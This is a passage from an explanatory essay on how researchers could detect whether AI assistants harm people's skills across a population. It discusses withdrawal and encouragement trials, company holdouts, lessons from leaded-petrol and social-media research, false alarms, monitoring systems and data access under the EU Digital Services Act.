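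Assistants could create a similar trap. A student might refuse to give up ChatGPT while classmates use it for graded coursework, yet prefer a course where nobody used it. Researchers could test this by asking students about both choices, with real money at stake. The answers would show only what students prefer. To find out whether students learn more without AI, researchers would have to withdraw assistants from whole classes and then test everyone under supervision.

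Withdrawal is harder to enforce with assistants than with Facebook. Researchers could check whether a Facebook profile was active, but someone who closes a ChatGPT account can open Gemini or read the AI summary above a list of search results. A serious trial would have to pay people to install software that blocks the main assistants on every device they own. It would also have to last for months, with repeated tests, so that the initial disruption could pass.

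Some people, such as those who rely on an assistant because of a disability, should not take part. Another objection is that a $100 payment puts more pressure on a poor student than on a rich one, and giving up AI could lower the poor student's marks if classmates keep using it. Withdrawing AI from a whole class avoids that disadvantage but makes it harder for anyone to refuse to take part.

### Encouraging people to use assistants

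If researchers can't control access, they can randomly encourage some people to use an assistant and leave everyone free to choose. As with the office licences, they then divide the difference in results between the two groups by the difference in use.

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tried this with a chatbot built for an econometrics course at a Chilean university, because the university's rules did not allow him to restrict access. Among students who got no emails, 51% used the chatbot, and emails raised that share by 11 percentage points. Midterm grades rose by 0.05 SD, with a standard error of 0.12.

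Dividing by 0.11 gives an effect of about half a standard deviation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.6 to +2.5 SD, too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. The Gallegos trial would have needed about 80 times as many students (1 ÷ 0.112²) to match the precision of a trial that moved everyone from no use to use. If the emails also reminded students to revise, the estimate would include the effect of that reminder as well as the effect of AI.

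Encouraging people to change how they use AI is more promising. Before the final exam, Gallegos sent a new random half of the students advice on using the chatbot as a tutor, such as asking it for practice questions and checking its answers. Their grades were 0.22 standard deviations higher than the other students'. The trial shows that better use can improve results even where almost everyone has access. It can't show whether AI had helped or harmed the class as a whole, because about 95% of the students without the advice already used other AI tools.

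Of the students who were not supposed to get the advice, 17% said they had received it from classmates, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Researchers could turn the experiment into a saturation trial by sending the advice to a different share of each class.

Encouraging people to use assistants is easier to justify than withdrawing them because nobody loses access. But if assistants prove harmful, researchers will have encouraged people to use something that harms them. They can reduce that risk by encouraging some heavy users to cut back instead, which would also reach people that a campaign to recruit new users can't.

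### Comparison groups held back by companies

Technology companies routinely withhold a new feature from a random group of users, called a holdout, to see what difference the feature makes. Most holdouts are brief, but Facebook has shown no ads to about 0.5% of its users for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in that group and found that they valued Facebook about as much as people who saw ads did.

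An AI company could run a similar experiment with far more people than it would need to recruit for a study. Setting aside 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would create a comparison group of 1.2 million. Denying them the assistant altogether would be of little use, because most would switch to a rival. But the company could withhold one feature, such as memory of past conversations, for several years, or give some people a default setting that offers hints before answers. The results would show which designs make people more or less capable, but not how assistants in general have affected them.

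The company can't tell from chat records alone whether users have lost a skill. If people in the holdout ask for help more often, they may have become more dependent, or they may have harder work. To find out, the company would need to invite random samples from both groups to supervised tests and check that similar people turned up from each. A holdout of scattered individuals would also miss spillovers, the effects of one person's use on others. The company could measure these by releasing a feature in randomly chosen cities first, or to different shares of the people in each city.

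Consent is an obstacle. In 2014, researchers caused an outcry when they reported that Facebook had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' feeds without asking for their specific consent. Withholding a feature could leave people without an improvement that makes the assistant safer, even if it seems milder than altering their feeds. Companies could ask users to join a long-term study and assign features at random among those who agree. The volunteers would not represent everyone, but the comparison between the randomly assigned groups would still be fair.

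The company also has a stake in the result, and it controls both the data and the decision to publish. It could reduce this conflict of interest by publicly registering the outcomes it will measure and its analysis plan in advance, and by giving outside researchers the right to publish whatever they find.

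## Reaching a verdict from several imperfect methods

Every method for detecting population-wide harm has limitations. National trends can't separate the effects of assistants from those of other changes, regional comparisons miss effects common to all regions, and trials are usually too short. Researchers faced the same difficulty with leaded petrol and social media, to which nearly everyone was also exposed. They came to a firm verdict on leaded petrol but still disagree about social media.

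### How the evidence on leaded petrol fitted together

In the early 1970s, everyone in Sweden was exposed to some lead from car exhausts, so there was no unexposed group to study. But some neighbourhoods had much more lead in the air than others, and levels fell by different amounts as the government tightened its limits on lead in petrol. *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling, 2020) used these differences to study the effects of lead on 800,000 children, following them into adulthood. The working paper version, *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (2017), gives the details.

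The measure of exposure was moss. Since 1975, Sweden's environmental agency has collected it every five years from about 1,000 places. Moss has no roots, so it takes up lead only from the air and rain, and its last three years of growth show the average level over that time. Grönqvist and colleagues estimated the lead level around each child's birthplace in early childhood, then compared children born in the same neighbourhood in different years:

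average outcome = the neighbourhood's usual level + a level shared by everyone born in those years + β × lead in moss + family and local characteristics + noise

This method is difference-in-differences with a dose instead of a yes-or-no exposure. Between 1975 and 1985, lead in moss fell by an average of 30 milligrams per kilogram. The last column shows the estimated effects multiplied by that decrease.

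| | Average | Effect of 10 mg/kg less lead | Effect of 30 mg/kg less lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grades at 16, percentile rank | 50.7 | +0.21 | +0.6 |
| Completed high school | 79% | +0.31 points | +0.9 points |
| Convicted of a crime by age 24 | 16.4% | −0.18 points | −0.5 points |

Effects this small could easily come from something else that changed in the same neighbourhoods. The case that lead caused them is strong because several other findings fit that explanation and would be hard to explain otherwise.

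One is the relation between dose and effect. Among boys, who accounted for most of the harm, fewer finished high school as lead rose, but only above about 30 mg/kg. For property crime, the threshold was about 65 mg/kg. These thresholds implied that when Sweden cut the maximum lead content of petrol from 0.4 to 0.15 grams per litre in 1980 and 1981, boys' school results would improve in neighbourhoods that had been above 30 mg/kg and stay the same elsewhere. Crime would not change in either group, because hardly any neighbourhood was still above 65 mg/kg.

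School results in the more polluted neighbourhoods began to improve with boys born in 1979, who were about one when the limit first fell. Results in the cleaner neighbourhoods did not detectably improve. Crime mostly stayed flat, although property crime may have fallen in the cleaner areas, where no fall was expected. The test was not fully independent, because data on many of the same children had been used to locate the thresholds.

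The biology fits too. Toddlers absorb more lead than older children, their blood levels peak at about age two, and animal experiments show that lead interferes with development. In one Swedish town, a 10% fall in the lead found in moss was accompanied by a 4.4% fall in the lead in schoolchildren's blood. Differences in family background could bias the neighbourhood comparison but not the animal experiments, whose results may not apply to people. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, a single mistake is unlikely to have produced both results.

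Grönqvist and colleagues also checked the main alternative explanations. Parents' education and income were not consistently related to changes in lead. Adjusting for cadmium, copper and zinc made little difference to most estimates, but the effect on violent crime was no longer statistically significant.

At these low doses, lead showed no consistent effect on scores in the army's cognitive tests, but it did on ratings of traits such as perseverance and emotional stability, so a researcher who measured only intelligence would have missed the harm. The threshold is in dispute, since other studies have often found that each extra unit of lead does more damage at low levels. HealthDay's *Increase in lead levels linked to worse school academic performance* (2025) describes a study of up to 305,256 children that compared levels above and below 3.5 micrograms per decilitre of blood, close to the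 Swedish threshold for finishing high school. Overall, a one-unit increase was associated with worse school results.

Estimating how much of a historical trend lead explains is harder still. A fall of half a percentage point is only about 3% of Swedish convictions, while an American study cited in the working paper attributed 56% of the 1990s decline in violent crime to reduced lead exposure. American children had more lead in their blood, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a researcher can be confident that lead did harm without knowing which figure is closer to the truth for another country.

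### Why researchers still disagree about social media

The same distinction appears in the dispute over social media and adolescent mental health. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) ask two separate questions: whether the platforms are safe for young people today, and whether the platforms caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety that began in the 2010s. They conclude that the platforms are unsafe and were a substantial cause of the rise, but accept that the second question is harder.

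The psychologist Candice Odgers disputes Haidt's account, arguing that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. She used a TED talk this April to criticise the growing number of bans, according to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*. The US National Academies concluded that published research did not show that social media had changed adolescent health at the population level (Mansfield, 2025). In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) point out that scientific organisations have reached different conclusions from similar evidence.

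Part of the disagreement is about what to average. One review of 226 studies found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and a broad measure of wellbeing, but 0.18 for anxiety and 0.13 for depression. Another review, of 27 experiments, found an average benefit of 0.088 SD from cutting back, with an interval that included zero. When other researchers split those experiments by length, people did worse after breaks of less than a week and better after longer ones. Haidt and Rausch prefer the narrower figures because their claim concerns anxiety and depression, especially among girls who use social media heavily. That is reasonable, but splitting data after seeing the overall result also makes it more likely that researchers will find patterns that arose by chance.

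Haidt and Odgers also disagree about the direction of cause and effect. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published on Haidt's site After Babel, contrasts two predictions across six studies that followed teenagers over time. Heavy use should predict later depression if Haidt is right, while depression should predict later use if Odgers is. But both could happen, and a third cause, such as trouble at home, could produce either pattern.

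Researchers disagree about how much social media has contributed to the rise in teenage depression. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of 32 trials in which cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 SD. Suppose symptoms follow a bell curve and 10% of teenagers are above the cutoff for depression. If social media raised everyone's symptoms by 0.19 SD, the share above the cutoff would rise to about 14%. That is a serious increase, but doubling the rate would take a shift of 0.44 SD. Critics conclude that something else must explain most of the rise.

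*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) objects that these trials address a different question. They usually measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks after years of use while her friends carry on, but the claim about the historical trend concerns a whole generation that joined and stayed for years. Someone who quits alone may still miss out on friends' plans, see posts on their phones and read news written to spread on social media.

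So small effects in trials are compatible with either a large or a small effect on the population, and Felton does not endorse Haidt's conclusion. Trials that assign whole groups would be more informative. Felton cites a 2026 trial of this kind as suggestive evidence that effects per person are larger when many people quit together, although only about a third of the other group members complied.

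Haidt and Rausch also cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, all of which found that mental health got worse after high-speed internet arrived. These studies can capture some spillovers, but fast internet also brought games, streaming and online pornography. Agreement among the four does not show that social media was responsible because, as Felton warns, combining studies that share a flaw does not remove it.

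On this evidence, heavy social media use probably harms some teenagers, but how much it contributed to the historical rise is very uncertain. AI assistants resemble social media more than lead because people choose how much to use them, the products keep changing, and no blood test can measure exposure.

### A procedure for judging claims about assistants

Anyone investigating a possible harm from assistants should start by listing the rival explanations and what each predicts. The table lists both for falling reading scores among teenagers.

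| Explanation | When scores fall | Who is affected | Which results change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants replace practice | After 2022, as use grows | Mainly older students | Homework marks rise, supervised results fall |
| Disrupted schooling in the pandemic | In the year groups affected | Depends on age in 2020 | Homework marks and supervised results both fall |
| Phones and social media | From the 2010s | Mainly teenagers | Supervised results fall, sleep gets worse |
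| Less effort on tests that don't count | Whenever motivation drops | Students with little at stake | PISA scores fall, graded exams hold steady |

The most useful predictions are those on which the explanations differ. For instance, ALEKS results rose when students were unsupervised and fell when they were supervised, which fits the first row much better than the second. Comparing age groups could provide another test. Most nine-year-olds in 2026 had not started school when the pandemic began, and they presumably use assistants less than teenagers do. If their reading recovers while 15-year-olds' reading keeps falling, the pandemic becomes a weaker explanation. Phones would still be a strong explanation, so no single comparison is enough.

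The next step is to choose methods likely to be wrong in different directions. Suppose researchers estimate from a national trend that assistants lowered students' scores by 8 points, but this figure probably includes some lasting damage from the pandemic. From a staggered rollout, they estimate a loss of 3 points, but this figure leaves out harm that reached every school. If both judgements about bias are right, the true loss is between 3 and 8 points, setting aside sampling error. If the effects shared by all schools were beneficial, the true loss could be less than 3 points, so researchers have to defend the direction of each bias.

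Repeating the same method is much less useful. Suppose ten studies each have a standard error of 2 points and the same bias of −3 points, while the true effect is zero. Averaging them would give a loss of 3 points with a margin of error of only 1.2. The combined result would look far more certain than any single study but would have the same bias.

#### Outcomes that AI should not affect

Researchers can look for hidden bias with a negative control, an outcome that the suspected bias would affect but the exposure should not. Suppose teenagers' writing scores fell 6 points more in regions where they use assistants heavily than elsewhere. If the scores of seven-year-olds, who hardly use assistants, also fell 4 points more in those regions, something else was probably lowering scores there. If it affected both age groups equally, assistants could account for only 2 of the 6 points.

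A good control has to respond to the same rival causes as the outcome being studied. Sprint times would be a poor control, because a shortage of good teachers could damage students' writing without changing how fast they run. Spillovers can also spoil a control. If teachers use AI to prepare lessons for seven-year-olds, assistants may have caused some of the 4 points, and subtracting all 4 would hide part of the effect.

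A variation uses an exposure that could not have caused the outcome. A student's AI use in 2026 can't have affected a test taken in 2021, so if it is correlated with the 2021 score, students who use AI more already differed from other students in 2021.

#### Do the estimates add up?

Finally, researchers should check whether effects on individuals, multiplied by the number of people affected, match the change in the population. Nobody has published this check for the county in the Chinese homework study.

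The same check can be applied to estimates for different causes. Suppose reading scores fell by 14 points, and separate studies attribute 8 points to the pandemic, 6 to phones and 7 to AI assistants. These estimates add up to 21 points, so either some of them are too large or something else raised scores by 7 points.

The causes may also work together. If students lose 6 points only when they have both a phone to distract them and an assistant to finish the homework, removing either would prevent the whole loss. So one study could correctly attribute 6 points to phones, and another could correctly attribute the same 6 points to assistants. Adding the two estimates would count the same loss twice.

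### The problem of false alarms

A monitoring team that tracks enough outcomes will eventually find a change that isn't real. Suppose it tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level and none of them has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Half of all false alarms will look like benefits. Across 20 independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false sign of harm, the chance of at least one such sign is 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%. The chance of at least one false sign of benefit is the same. A false alarm is somewhat less likely when outcomes move together, as reading and vocabulary do, but it may then appear in several outcomes at once and be mistaken for confirmation.

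Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from testing every outcome and reporting only the significant ones. They can name one main outcome, or test all 20 outcomes against a stricter threshold of 0.25% (5% ÷ 20). They can also repeat the study on new people and count a result only if it is significant again in the same direction. The table compares these plans for studies large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level.

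| Plan | Chance of any false alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of detecting a given real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test 20 outcomes at 5% | 64% | 80% |
| Register one main outcome | 5% | 80% if it is the affected outcome |
| Test 20 outcomes at 0.25% | 5% | 41% |
| Test 20 outcomes at 5%, then replicate | 2.5% | 64% |

The stricter threshold halves the chance of detecting a real effect. Replication works better but requires a second study and takes longer.

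Replication also makes a positive result much more believable. Suppose a team studies 100 outcomes and assistants have changed 10 of them. The first round will correctly flag about 8 and falsely flag about 4.5, so 36% of the alarms will be false. After a replication, about 6.4 real effects and 0.1 false alarms will remain, so fewer than 2% of the alarms will be false.

These calculations account only for chance. If families in high-use regions are also moving away, or if the test has become harder, a second study with the same design will probably find the same false effect. It is better to replicate in another country or with another method.

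Registration has to cover the analysis as well as the outcomes, because choices about the analysis can reverse a result, as they may have done in the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban. The 2026 results of NAEP, the American school test, are due in early 2027, so researchers can still register which grades, subjects and earlier trend they will use.

### Acting too soon or too late

How much evidence to demand also depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose p is the probability that an assistant is harmful, H is the harm that restricting it now would prevent, and C is the benefit people would lose if it were harmless. Acting now is better when:

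p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

If H is three times C, it makes sense to act once the probability of harm exceeds 25%. If H and C are equal, the threshold is 50%.

Haidt and Rausch argue that needlessly making children wait until 16 for social media would do little harm, while wrongly calling it safe would be catastrophic. They ask readers to judge whether harm is more likely than not, but their view of these two errors implies a threshold well below 50%. They also say the benefits teenagers report are irrelevant to whether the product is safe. Those benefits, such as feeling more connected to their friends' lives (74%), matter for deciding what to do because they are part of C.

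C could be large for assistants, because the trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled found a learning gain on average and many adults rely on assistants at work. A general ban would therefore need stronger evidence than a rule that students do some of their practice in class without devices. The classroom rule would sacrifice little of this benefit, is easy to reverse, and is useful even if AI turns out to be harmless.

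Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is likely to come. Suppose assistants lower unaided skill by 1 point a year, and the estimated difference between schools with and without access has a standard error of 1.5 points. A study comparing these schools would need about four years to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If every school has access after three years, the gap never exceeds 3 points, and the chance of detecting it peaks at about 52%. A government that waits should therefore keep some comparison groups without access.

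Sweden began limiting lead in petrol in 1970, before the harm was certain and almost fifty years before Grönqvist and colleagues published their estimates for adults. The gradual reductions protected children and created the differences in exposure that made the later study possible.

### What a monitoring system would need

That study also depended on routine records. The moss survey measured exposure, government registers recorded the children's later outcomes, and blood samples from about 120 schoolchildren a year in two municipalities helped check that lead in moss reflected lead in people. A monitoring system for AI assistants would need an equivalent of all three.

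**Repeated supervised tests** would cover adults as well as students, take place every year and reuse a secret set of questions. Each test would ban AI in one part and allow it in another. The system would also need negative controls and questions about beliefs.

**Fixed panels.** Testing the same people each time measures change much more precisely than drawing a new sample. If people's scores in successive years have a correlation of 0.8, a panel is as precise as separate samples five times as large (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). But if 10% of members leave each year, only 59% will remain after five years, and those who leave may be the ones whose skills have changed most. People also improve with practice at the test. Adding new members every year would help replace those who leave, and the new members' first scores would show how people do without practice.

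**Regional data on use.** Companies would report how many people in each region use their assistants each month, by age group and broad purpose. Volunteers could share their full histories to show how well the regional figures reflect what people actually do, serving the same purpose as the Swedish blood samples.

An independent body should run the system and decide beforehand what size of change will trigger a closer look. It should publish every result, including improvements and findings of no change, because otherwise the public will hear mostly about the alarms.

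### Can researchers get the companies' data?

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get data from very large online services, and it will soon apply to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so researchers can't yet use the designation to demand data.

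*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of data access under Article 40 of the act. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study "systemic risks" to society or how well a company is reducing them. Article 40(12) also covers researchers without vetting, but only for publicly accessible data on the service. This second kind of access will probably be of little use for studying ChatGPT, because most conversations are private.

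It isn't settled whether these rights cover the chatbot itself. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't use it. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators or courts disagree, researchers might learn how ChatGPT chooses its news sources but not how many students use it for homework.

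Article 40(4) more clearly covers AI-written answers inside a search engine. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

Researchers will also have to show that their question concerns a systemic risk. The Commission's list of these risks includes effects on minors, mental wellbeing and elections, so a study of political beliefs should qualify fairly easily, but a study of gradual loss of programming skill among adults may not. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that ChatGPT will also have to undergo annual independent audits, but OpenAI will choose the auditors.

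The designation creates no right to data about Claude or Doubao, which would need their own designations. Even with full access to ChatGPT's records, researchers would have to link them, with each person's consent, to results from supervised tests, or compare regional test results with regional counts of users. The counts will be easier to request in January because OpenAI wouldn't have to hand over anyone's conversations.
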